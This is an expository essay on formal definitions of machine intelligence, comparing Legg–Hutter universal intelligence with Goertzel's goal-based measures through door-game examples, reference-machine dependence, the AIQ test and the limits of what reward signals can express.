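Suppose the agent gets a single attempt. If it knows the goal, it opens the right door every time. If it doesn't, it opens door 1 with some probability p₁, door 2 with probability p₂, and so on. Its average over the sixteen goals is (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆)/16. The probabilities add up to 1, so the average is 1/16 whatever the agent does. Even AIXI would do no better. (This is a small case of what learning theorists call a no-free-lunch result.)

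The same reasoning gives a general rule. An agent that knows its goal can use the best policy for each goal, while an uninformed agent has to use one policy for all of them. So, with g for the goal,

average over g of [max over π of V(π, g)] ≥ max over π of [average over g of V(π, g)].

The difference between the two sides is the value of being told. It is 15/16 of a point in the single attempt.

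Being told the goal gives an agent a smaller relative advantage when it has more attempts at the same goal. An uninformed agent can search systematically, opening a new door each time until one earns a point, and then keep opening that door. By attempt n it has tried at most n doors, so its chance of earning a point on that attempt is n/16. Its expected total over sixteen attempts is 1/16 + 2/16 + … + 16/16 = 8.5 points, the highest any uninformed agent can average, compared with 16 for the informed agent.

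| Attempts at one goal | Agent told the goal | Best average without being told | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.63 | 16% |
| 16 | 16 | 8.5 | 53% |
| 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 992.5 | 99% |

From sixteen attempts onward, the searcher's loss stays at 7.5 points, so it matters less the longer the game lasts. Now suppose a bell rings every sixteen attempts and someone draws a new goal door at random. The informed agent still never misses, but the searcher has to start again and loses another 7.5 points each time the goal changes. It never averages more than 53 percent, however long the game lasts.

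Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward also affects the comparison. If the goal stays the same but the prizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the informed agent has a value of 1 and the best searcher only about 1/8.

These figures are for an agent that receives its goal before its first attempt. In Goertzel's notation, each cycle's goal comes after that cycle's action, so on a literal reading the agent would make its first attempt without knowing its goal. Putting the goal before the action, as Legg and Hutter do with perceptions, avoids this.

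### Finding out a goal and pursuing it

An agent that isn't told its goal can score badly because it is slow to find the right door, or because it is bad at opening the door once found. A forgetful searcher opens doors at random until one earns points, then keeps opening that one. A dawdler searches systematically, but opens nothing on one attempt in seven, at random. The table compares their expected points over sixteen attempts at one goal with those of the systematic searcher.

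| Agent | Told the goal | Not told the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic searcher | 16 | 8.5 |
| Forgetful searcher | 16 | 6.3 |
| Dawdler | 13.7 | 6.4 |

The forgetful searcher and the dawdler look almost the same in the last column but differ in the middle one, because only the dawdler is bad at pursuing a goal it already knows. Testing each agent both ways therefore gives a score for pursuit and a drop that reflects how much worse the agent does when it has to find out the goal. The drop doesn't measure search alone, since dawdling slows the search too. Still, testing both ways answers much of Legg and Hutter's worry that an animal test confounds solving a task with learning what the task is.

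You can only run this comparison on an agent that understands a description of its goal, which rules out dogs and flies. Schaul and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem by splitting the agent's time into a learning phase and an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch and can't switch back. Rewards from the learning phase don't count, the environment resets at the switch, and the score is the average reward per completed episode in the evaluation phase. In the door game, with each attempt as an episode, the systematic searcher needs at most fifteen attempts to identify the right door. It can then switch and score 1 per attempt, like an agent that knew the goal from the start.

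Schaul and colleagues introduced the two phases because counting every reward can make an agent too cautious to explore. They also considered scoring improvement from early to late trials, but an agent could raise its score by playing badly at first. Letting the agent choose when to switch phases removes that incentive. Because they include the reward rules in the environment, as Legg and Hutter do, their design does not separate learning the goal from learning the world, and an agent may spend its learning phase on either one.

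Another approach keeps goals separate until the test begins. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws goals from their own distribution and then "compiles" each into a task consisting of an environment and a utility function. Any further interaction needed to refine the goal counts against the agent. An agent that had to ask which door was meant would lose points for asking, rather than for opening the wrong doors.

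An agent that knows its goal can still fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates these causes by placing an agent's performance on a scale where 0 is the performance of a baseline that makes no use of the agent's capabilities and 1 is what the agent would achieve by using them fully. An agent that is bad at measuring won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has. The dawdler's score depends on why it pauses. The baseline, opening doors at random, earns an average of 1 point in sixteen attempts. If the dawdler could have opened a door every time, its goal-directedness is (13.7 − 1)/(16 − 1), or about 0.85. If it can't control the pauses, its goal-directedness is 1.

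### Environments that announce the goal

A defender of folding can reply that Legg and Hutter's definition allows an environment to tell the agent what to do. For example, an environment could pick one of the sixteen doors at random in each round, send a symbol for that door as an observation, and give a reward only if the agent then opens it. If the rewards are small enough, this environment belongs to E, the set that Υ sums over. An agent that ignores the symbols gets a sixteenth of the available reward. An agent that understands them can get all of it, but only by adopting a new goal in each round.

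Goertzel's measure can be folded into an environment in this way. The environment draws dynamics and a goal with probabilities ν and γ, includes a description of the goal in each observation, and gives the goal function's value as the reward. E also contains this environment if the weights and goal functions are computable, the tester has chosen one interval for each goal, and the rewards fit under the cap after scaling. An agent's value there is its pragmatic general intelligence, apart from the scaling. So Υ already includes tests in which success depends on retargeting.

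But an announced goal only helps an agent that knows what the announcement means. Sixteen symbols can stand for sixteen doors in 16! ways, or about 21 trillion, and an agent that doesn't start with the code has to learn it from rewards. If it searches for each symbol's door separately, it makes 7.5 wrong guesses per symbol on average, or 120 in total. It makes fewer if it also rules out doors it has already matched to other symbols. In a thousand rounds with equal prizes, an agent that guesses wrong 120 times loses 12 percent of the reward.

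The code also lowers the environment's weight. A regular code, such as "symbol n means door n", has a short description. Specifying an arbitrary code among 21 trillion takes log₂(16!), or about 44 bits, and most codes have no description much shorter than that. Those 44 bits divide the environment's weight by about 21 trillion, so an agent with one arbitrary code built in gains almost nothing from environments that use it. English takes far more than 44 bits to describe, so environments with goals given in English have even smaller weights, unless the reference machine has English built in. Yet present-day AI systems are easy to redirect largely because they can follow instructions in English.

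Together, arbitrary codes still affect an agent's score. An environment can draw a code at random at the start and keep it for the rest of the game. Its program doesn't need to contain the 44 bits that specify the code, so it can be short and have a much larger weight. An agent's value in this environment is its average over all 21 trillion codes. An agent that learns codes quickly does well on that average, while one with a fixed built-in code does no better than chance.

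An agent's Υ score thus rises appreciably if it can learn to understand announcements, but very little if it already understands a particular complicated language. Already understanding the language is more useful to someone who wants to redirect an existing system.

Goertzel's definition gives the agent the goal g without specifying the notation. An agent that can't read the notation still receives rewards, but has to search as if it hadn't been told the goal. The notation also affects how much the agent is told. "Door 13" and "the door whose number is the smallest prime factor of 221" specify the same goal, but the second requires the agent to do arithmetic. Any notation a tester chooses will favour some agents over others.

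### Intellectual breadth

Π is a single total, so it doesn't show whether an agent succeeds at many goals or only at a few heavily weighted ones. The 2010 abstract also mentions a measure of an intelligent system's "degree of generality", intended to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. Goertzel gives a measure of this kind in the 2021 review and calls it intellectual breadth.

Intellectual breadth is calculated over contexts, each consisting of an environment, a goal and a time interval. A context's score is the agent's expected reward divided by the computing resources it uses, multiplied by the context's weight. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives that context's share, p. Intellectual breadth is the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 if all the success comes from a single context, and log₂ n bits if the success is spread evenly over n contexts, so four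 equal shares give 2 bits.

In the door game with one attempt and equal weights and costs, an agent that knows the goal has a breadth of 4 bits. An uninformed agent that picks a door at random also has a breadth of 4 bits, because it succeeds equally often at all sixteen goals, even though it succeeds only one time in sixteen. An agent that always opens door 3 has a breadth of 0. Breadth ignores how often the random agent fails partly by design, since Goertzel describes it as "largely orthogonal" to the degree of capability. It therefore needs to be read alongside a performance score.

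One drawback is that an agent's breadth can increase when it gets worse at a goal. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time at one goal and 30 percent of the time at another, its shares are 3/4 and 1/4 and its breadth is 0.81 bits. If its success at the first goal falls to 30 percent, its breadth rises to 1 bit.

The division by resources comes from a second version of Goertzel's measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, which gives higher scores to agents that use less computation. Schaul and colleagues call such weighting "seriously flawed", because an agent that acts randomly and extremely fast has its low reward multiplied by a large number. Suppose a random door-opener uses one unit of computation per attempt, while an agent that reads its goal uses twenty. The random agent scores 0.0625 points per unit and the reader scores 0.05, although the reader always succeeds. Schaul and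 colleagues prefer to give every agent a fixed time budget. Goertzel also mentions treating low resource use as a separate objective and balancing it against achievement.

Even with equal resources, total breadth doesn't distinguish goal breadth from environment breadth. If all weights are equal, an agent that achieves four goals in one world and an agent that achieves one goal in four worlds each have four equal shares, so both have a breadth of 2 bits.

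The chain rule of entropy, which Goertzel does not apply to breadth in the 2021 review, separates them. Let W be the world and G the goal in a context picked at random according to the shares, with one fixed interval for each pair. Then

H(W, G) = H(W) + H(G | W).

H(G | W) is the entropy left in the goal once the world is known, so it measures how widely the agent's success is spread over goals within a world. H(W) is 0 and H(G | W) is 2 bits for the agent with four goals in one world, while H(W) is 2 bits and H(G | W) is 0 for the agent with one goal in four worlds.

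This version of the rule can mislead about an agent that achieves a different goal in each of four worlds, like the diagonal agent in the grid of sixteen pairs. H(W) is 2 bits, which looks like environment breadth. But the agent never achieves the same goal in two worlds. Environment breadth requires a fixed goal, so H(W | G) measures it better. The remainder is the overlap between W and G, or how much knowing the world reveals about which goal the agent achieves there. (Information theorists call this mutual information.) The three parts add up to the total:

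H(W, G) = H(G | W) + H(W | G) + overlap.

| Successes, with equal weights | Total | Goal breadth, H(G \| W) | Environment breadth, H(W \| G) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals in one world | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One goal in four worlds | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A different goal in each of four worlds | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All four goals in all four worlds | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Goal breadth in this sense still differs from retargetability. Over sixteen attempts at each goal, a systematic searcher that tries the doors in random order succeeds equally often, on average, at all sixteen goals. It therefore has 4 bits of goal breadth, the same as the agent that knows its goals, even though the searcher loses 7.5 points with each new goal and the informed agent loses none.

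## What decides how much goals count in the score?

Goertzel's measure lets the tester choose how much each goal counts. Universal intelligence has no such setting, because the reference machine fixes the weight of every combination of dynamics and goal. If all goals counted equally, every agent that has to learn its goal from rewards would get the same score.

### Equal weights

In a simple world with two buttons and three rounds, an agent presses one button per round and observes only its reward. A goal function gives a reward of 0 or 1 after each press, depending on the presses so far. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible sequences of one, two or three presses, so there are 2^14, or 16,384, goal functions. An agent passes through only three of the 14 sequences, and half of the goal functions give a reward of 1 at each, so every agent's total reward averages 1.5 across the goal functions.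 Learning from past rewards doesn't help. If an agent has pressed left twice and received 1 both times, exactly half of the goal functions that fit this record reward a third left press, and exactly half reward a switch to the right.

Like the single attempt at the sixteen doors, this is a no-free-lunch result. The name comes from a theorem by Wolpert and Macready about optimisation algorithms. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves a similar result for a finite version of the Legg–Hutter measure. Its environments are finite state machines, which have a limited number of internal states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight, each run has a time limit, and no machine may ever return to an earlier state. Every agent's score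 then equals the average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5.

The proof pairs machines that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. A machine passes through that state at most once, so the agent has the same experiences with both machines until it gets there. The agent is therefore equally likely to collect either reward, whatever its policy.

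The paired machines have the same dynamics, so the argument works for each set of dynamics separately, and reweighting the dynamics cannot make agents' scores differ. An agent could know the dynamics perfectly and still score 0.5. Equal weights over dynamics do less harm to the measure, because agents' scores can still differ. If the goal is to press the left button, for example, an agent that always presses left gets the maximum score in every world, and an agent that always presses right gets zero.

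The ban on returning to a state is essential. Suppose there are two levers, each of which either always pays 1 or never pays, and all four combinations have equal weight. An agent that tries the left lever, and moves to the right one if the left doesn't pay, earns 7.25 on average in ten rounds. An agent that picks at random earns 5. The first agent does better because the reward in one round carries information about the next. Hibbard defends the ban by arguing that the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from repeating a state exactly. People still learn, because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

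Edmonds used Wolpert and Macready's theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights aren't uniform. This is a good answer, but it means the measure can only distinguish agents by favouring some goals over others.

### Which goals does simplicity favour?

Suppose an agent answers yes or no a hundred times and earns a hundredth of a point whenever its answer matches a hidden key. It sees only its rewards, so the dynamics are trivial and each of the 2^100 possible keys is a different goal. A few keys, such as "always yes" or "alternate yes and no", have very short programs, but most have no pattern, and fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the key.

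Each patternless key has a tiny weight, but there are so many of them that their combined weight need not be negligible. Because their individual weights are similar, agents roughly tie on these keys, as in the no-free-lunch result. An agent that beats 50 percent on some of them falls short by about as much on others. Differences between agents come mainly from the keys with a pattern, and the simplest patterns count most.

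The same concentration affects the whole measure. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would have about 95 percent of the weight. This estimate is rough, and on most machines even a simple game takes far more than 4 bits to describe. But Hibbard points out that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score on any reference machine. The weights add up to at most 1, so a finite set of the heaviest environments can account for all but a thousandth of the total, or all but a millionth, leaving the rest to the infinitely many other environments and their goals.

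Some of the most heavily weighted environments don't distinguish between agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe observe that "always output the same observation and reward" is a highly probable environment on many reference machines. All agents do equally well in it. The same is true of Legg and Hutter's complex world with constant maximum reward, which keeps its tiny weight even though no agent can fail in it.

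A long description does not guarantee a hard task either. In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, the environment behaves without a pattern for 1,000 cycles and then repeats those cycles forever, so an agent with a good memory eventually finds it easy. In another, only one sequence of actions leads to the complicated part. If a goal function has an elaborate schedule of prizes that starts only after one sequence of twenty button presses, an agent pressing two buttons at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it. The schedule still adds its full length to the description, which lowers the weight of the whole environment, including the simple part that agents see.

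Legg and Hutter justify the weights by saying that a test should reward agents, on average, for preferring simple hypotheses. Hibbard objects that although shorter answers may be better, the programs in the measure are questions. Longer questions are usually harder, so they should arguably count for more. He concedes that weight can't keep increasing with length, because infinitely many environments can share a finite total weight only if the weights eventually shrink towards zero. Similarly, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe aren't convinced that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at everything.

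The appeal to simplicity also seems more convincing for dynamics than for goals. Simple laws have long predicted how the world behaves, whereas a person's wants may take a long time to describe. A preference for simple goals is still a sensible starting point. A dog, for example, does well to guess that its trainer wants the ball fetched before it considers more elaborate possibilities. But this doesn't show that an extra bit in the goal should lower an environment's weight in the score by exactly as much as an extra bit in the dynamics.

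### The choice of reference machine

The length of a description also depends on the language. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a reference machine like Lisp would favour environments with a compact description in terms of lists, while one like Prolog would favour environments built on logical rules. For any two machines, switching between them changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed constant. But even a constant of 20 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million.

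Hibbard showed that the choice of reference machine can let one environment dominate the score. Given any environment, such as chess, and any ordinary reference machine, one can build a new machine that produces chess when it receives the one-bit program "1". The new machine runs an ordinary program only if eleven zeros come first, and no other program works. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have less than 0.001. Deep Blue would score close to 0.5 on this machine, while an agent that mastered everything except chess would score less than 0.001.

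Such a machine favours one environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a machine can also favour one policy. For any policy π that a computer can carry out, even "do nothing", and any margin ε > 0, some reference machine gives π a score within ε of the highest score that any agent can get on that machine. The proof assumes finitely many possible actions and perceptions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount that makes the distant future count for little.

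The main step is to add an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture of all environments as long as the agent does what π would do, but gives 0 reward forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply the original weights by ε/2. An agent that follows π gets no evidence about whether it is in the added environment or the original mixture, so their relative weights don't change. With ε = 0.01, the added environment keeps about 99 percent of the weight, so an agent that deviates can expect a reward of less than 0.01 from then on. If the expected reward for following π is more than 0.01, the best agent has to follow π.

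This holds only while π's expected future reward stays above the threshold. Leike and Hutter therefore choose a number of steps after which the remaining reward hardly matters, and set the threshold low enough that π stays above it throughout those steps. The best agent copies π for that long, so its total reward can exceed π's only slightly. Apart from scaling, π's own expected reward is the same as before, so π looks intelligent because the new machine lowers the rewards other agents can expect.

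Lowering a score is simpler. AIXI has the highest score on its own reference machine. But another machine can give nearly all the weight to an environment where the reward is 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action and 1 forever if it starts with any other. AIXI then scores at most some small ε, and any agent with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" unless somebody finds a natural reference machine.

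They also found a reference machine on which all agents tie if only the first m steps count. With two buttons, each program starts with m extra bits that determine the steps in which the buttons swap meanings. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so whatever the agent presses, the rest of the program receives every sequence of presses equally often. Simplicity weights alone therefore don't rule out a no-free-lunch result, because the result also depends on the reference machine.

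### Trading goals against dynamics

A similar construction can favour either a breadth of goals or a breadth of worlds. For a world D and a goal G, machine A has 16 built-in five-bit programs, all starting with 1, which produce 16 different goals in D, including G. Machine B uses the same 16 programs to produce the goal G in 16 different worlds, including D. Both machines also run any program for an ordinary reference machine if ten zeros are put in front of it. Each built-in environment then has a weight of 1/32, and everything else has less than 0.001 in total.

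In this example, success in an environment counts as 1 and failure as 0. One agent achieves all 16 goals in world D, and another achieves goal G in all 16 worlds. If neither achieves anything else, they score as follows.

| Agent | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen goals in one world | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| One goal in sixteen worlds | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Both columns use the same agents and the same formula, so the weight the measure gives to goals relative to dynamics depends on the reference machine. A claim that Υ gives the two kinds of breadth equal weight, or gives one more than the other, has no definite meaning until someone names the machine.

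### Proposed remedies

**Small machines.** Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. One way to enforce this limit is to require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. This excludes the machine on which all agents tie for a thousand steps, because ordinary programs need a thousand extra bits to run on it. But it can still allow Leike and Hutter's punishing machine with ε = 0.001, where ordinary programs need only ten extra bits. The translation program in the other direction has to include the favoured policy, but it can still be short if that policy is "do nothing".

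Leike and Hutter object that requiring a small machine only moves the problem, since somebody still has to choose the standard machine. They also report that Müller tried to avoid such a choice by looking for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. So a small machine may avoid the most contrived results, but smallness alone doesn't determine how much goals should count relative to dynamics.

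Legg and Veness mention another defence, which Legg and Hutter had suggested earlier. If agents can practise on sample environments before the test, a very powerful agent such as AIXI will do well on any machine, because it can learn which environments the machine gives more weight. This helps the most powerful agents more than the limited ones that people build.

**Ordinary programming languages.** Hibbard would write environments in an ordinary numerical language and set a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum stops a handful of tiny environments from dominating the score. The maximum makes the number of environments finite, so longer programs can count for more than shorter ones. Numerical observations make it easier for agents to recognise similar situations, as people do in the physical world. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it is unclear where to set the minimum. Without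 simple environments, a test can't assess agents of low intelligence, and large environments usually take longer to give a reliable result.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prefer to put conditions on the environments. They require that the agent's actions can affect its rewards at every point. This excludes environments with constant rewards or dead ends where actions no longer matter. An action may still have irreversible effects, as long as later actions continue to affect rewards. They also want environments to be balanced in their expected scores, so that it makes sense to combine the results. According to Legg and Veness, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested zero as the natural score for an agent that acts at random.

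One way to balance a test is to pair each environment with a twin that reverses the rewards, which changes how much goals count. In the Two Coins Game, the head-counter, which ignores the payouts, does as badly under the reversed rule as it does well under the original. It averages 50 percent, the same as random guessing. The same is true of any agent that ignores its rewards, however well it understands the dynamics. Learning the goal isn't enough for a high score either. The payout-watcher, which learns the rule but wrongly assumes that the coins are fair, averages only 50.5 percent over both kinds of coins. Balancing removes the credit for pursuing one fixed goal in many worlds, but it doesn't determine which goals belong in the test or how much each pair should count.

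Goertzel gives goals and environments separate weights. The choice of weights still isn't objective, but others can see and change how much the goals count. A tester can vary the goal weights while keeping the environment weights fixed, and check whether the ranking of the agents changes. Goertzel's agents also receive their goals as inputs, so they can escape the no-free-lunch tie even if every goal counts equally.

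Hand-picked environments also have biases. Legg and Veness describe a test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that used worlds with three, six or nine states and random transitions between them. The rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed random path. People did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

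### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness turned universal intelligence into a practical test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity by generating environments as random programs. Its reference machine is an extended version of BF, a programming language by Urban Müller with eight instructions, such as "add one", "read" and "write". A random generator adds instructions until it produces the symbol that ends the program. Each extra instruction makes a particular program less likely, so short programs come up more often and the test needs no explicit weights.

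In each cycle, the program can read a record of the agent's actions. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second becomes the observation. For example, a program with one "read" and two "writes" reads a symbol from the record and writes it twice, once as the reward and once as the observation. The goal and the dynamics share the same "read" instruction, so a tester can't look up a separate length for either. Another instruction writes a random symbol, which allows for chance events.

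Some programs never stop, and no method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness therefore discarded every program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in any cycle. About 90 percent of programs stayed within this limit. They also discarded programs that lacked either a "read" or a "write" instruction, which eliminated many of the constant-reward environments. Finally, they deleted pointless code, such as instructions that add one and immediately subtract it.

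Almost 40 percent of the remaining programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness looked through a variety of environments and found that programs of fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting, while many programs of 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. To get more precise scores from the same amount of computing, they sampled programs of 20 to 40 symbols more often and corrected for this in the final average.

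They tested six kinds of agent:

- Random presses buttons at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward for each action, ignores its observations, and usually picks the best-paying action.
- Q(0) and Q(λ) are two versions of Q-learning.
- HLQ(λ) is a further version that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead.

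In runs of 100,000 cycles, MC-AIXI scored highest, and Random scored zero, as the design guarantees. With less time to learn, every agent except Random scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model takes a long time to learn. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it had more time to plan. Giving its model a longer history seemed to stop helping after a depth of eight, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

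The ranking matches what most researchers would have predicted, which is some evidence that a simple reference machine gives sensible results. Legg and Veness call the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem" with the measure, and acknowledge that one machine is only one data point. They also used the test itself to help choose the best-performing settings for each agent.

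Small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference to the ranking of agents. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols, the size of the observations and the computing limit. They also swapped the order in which programs write the reward and the observation. This swap bears on the trade between goals and dynamics, because a program has to write the first item before the second, so the order affects which one takes fewer instructions. But every agent in the test except Random learns from its rewards, and none of them resembles the head-counter. The test therefore doesn't show that the ranking would also be stable for agents whose strengths lie in different kinds of breadth.

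The test includes one change that affects only the goal. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse all its rewards, and Legg and Veness ran each program with both settings, so the two runs have the same dynamics but opposite goals. An agent that ignores its rewards will on average lose in one run exactly what it gains in the other, so its AIQ will be zero even if it predicts every observation perfectly.

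Legg and Veness used the paired runs only to reduce random error. The reduction was very large for Random, whose results in the two runs nearly cancelled out, and usually modest for the other agents. Averaging the two runs hides whether an agent did equally well with both goals or much better with one. Reporting the two results separately would give a limited measure of goal breadth for every program in the test, without extra computation.

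## Which goals can a reward signal carry?

Folding replaces a goal with rewards, so it works for every goal only if rewards can express every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that they can. His reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward, that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that if this is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy defined it, then a good enough method for maximising reward would be all that AI needs.

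Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward can depend on. In Legg and Hutter's framework, a reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Most practical systems use simpler rewards, which express fewer goals.

### Rewards that depend only on the latest step

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such rewards cannot express some tasks. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the maximum and every other policy earns less. No Markov reward function can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any of the four directions but has to stick to it.

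A smaller example, adapted from theirs, shows why. A light alternates between red and green, and the agent presses left or right each time. The task is to use one button for red and the other for green, and either assignment is acceptable. Suppose a Markov reward gives a for left and b for right on red, and c for left and d for right on green. Over one red light and one green light, the two acceptable policies receive a + d and b + c. Always pressing left yields a + c, and always pressing right yields b + d. Each pair of policies totals a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies can't both receive more reward than the other two. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor.

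The problem disappears if the reward may also depend on the previous press. The environment can then reward the agent on green whenever the agent's press differs from its last press on red. If the agent also has to keep the same assignment forever, the environment can check the whole history before it gives a reward.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike.

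These results depend on defining a task by more than its best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. The environment could reward every action that matches the policy. They prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because learning algorithms often can't find the best one. The whole ranking matters for Υ for a similar reason, since Υ also scores imperfect agents.

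### When does reward suffice?

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies. A goal, for them, is a preference order over prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories. They build on four conditions by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
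- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when some utility function u represents them, so that better prospects have higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward can express the preferences if and only if they also meet a fifth condition. Under this condition, putting the same step before two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that may depend on the step but not on the futures.

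The task with the lights breaks this fifth condition. The person prefers to press right on green after pressing left on red, but prefers left on green after pressing right on red. An earlier step can only multiply a later preference by a factor from 0 to 1, which may weaken or erase it but can't reverse it.

With history-based rewards, the fifth condition is unnecessary. After each step, the environment can pay the resulting change in utility:

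reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus a constant. For example, suppose somebody would rather have 5 points for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5 points. But if utility is the square root of the total, 5 points have a utility of about 2.24, while the gamble's average utility is about 1.66. The environment can give the increase in the square root as the reward after each step. A Markov reward can't do this in general, because the value of the next point depends on how many the agent already has.

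History-based rewards are harder to work with, however. Pressing one of two buttons twenty times can produce more than a million different histories, and a reward function may treat each one differently. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and concluded that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. This difficulty matters less for Legg and Hutter's measure, which is incomputable anyway.

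### What history-based rewards still leave out

Even a history-based reward can't distinguish two policies that always produce the same histories. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues' definition excludes such goals because it judges policies only by what happens. That is reasonable for most purposes, but someone may care how a guard would behave in an emergency, even if one never happens.

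Skalse and Abate describe a related class of goals, such as always being able to return to the starting point. An agent can achieve this without ever going back. Suppose the door behind it locks silently in one world and stays open in another. If the agent never tries the door, its history is the same in both worlds, so a single goal function must give it the same reward in both. A tester who knows the dynamics can reward staying put in the open world but not in the locked one. However, that takes two goal functions for what most people would call one goal, which complicates any test of environment breadth. Abel and colleagues found a similar problem with Markov rewards. A task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function works in all of them.

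Some goals concern the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose an agent has one concert ticket to give to either Ann or Ben, and its goal is to make the lower of their two chances as high as possible. Giving the ticket directly to either person leaves the other with no chance, so it is better to choose at random, with even odds. However, the expected reward for choosing at random is the average of the rewards for the two gifts. If those rewards are equal, the random choice earns the same, and if they differ, it earns less than the gift with the higher reward.

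This goal breaks the independence condition. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only by adding them up with fixed weights, which rules out maximising the lowest one. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages, such as "break at most one parcel a day on average", can also break independence. But a history-based reward can express the rule "a day with two broken parcels counts for nothing", because that rule can be applied to each history separately.

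Using several reward signals would relax some of these restrictions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. In the game with the lights, one signal could count left presses and another right presses, and a policy would be acceptable if it scored on both in every cycle. Υ can't use this remedy because it has only one signal per environment.

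A single number also makes any two outcomes comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that reward can't encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers consider incomparable. Incomparability differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would choose whichever option came with an extra dollar, while a person who can't compare the options may still be unable to choose.

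### Real numbers and endless improvements

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that real-valued rewards are too restrictive for some goals. Suppose a robotic surgeon could make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the last, but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly" means a difference of at least some fixed r > 0, the reward for the nth mistake after the first must be at least nr lower than the reward for the first. For a large enough n, it falls below any number chosen for the patient's death, so no assignment of real numbers fits these preferences.

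This proof depends on the fixed margin. Rewards of −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on would rank the mistakes correctly and keep them above −1 for death, but the differences between successive mistakes would become negligible. Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward makes the problem more common. If total reward must stay between 0 and 1 and a significant difference is at least 0.01, only 101 levels fit, so even "each additional dollar is significantly better" cannot be represented exactly.

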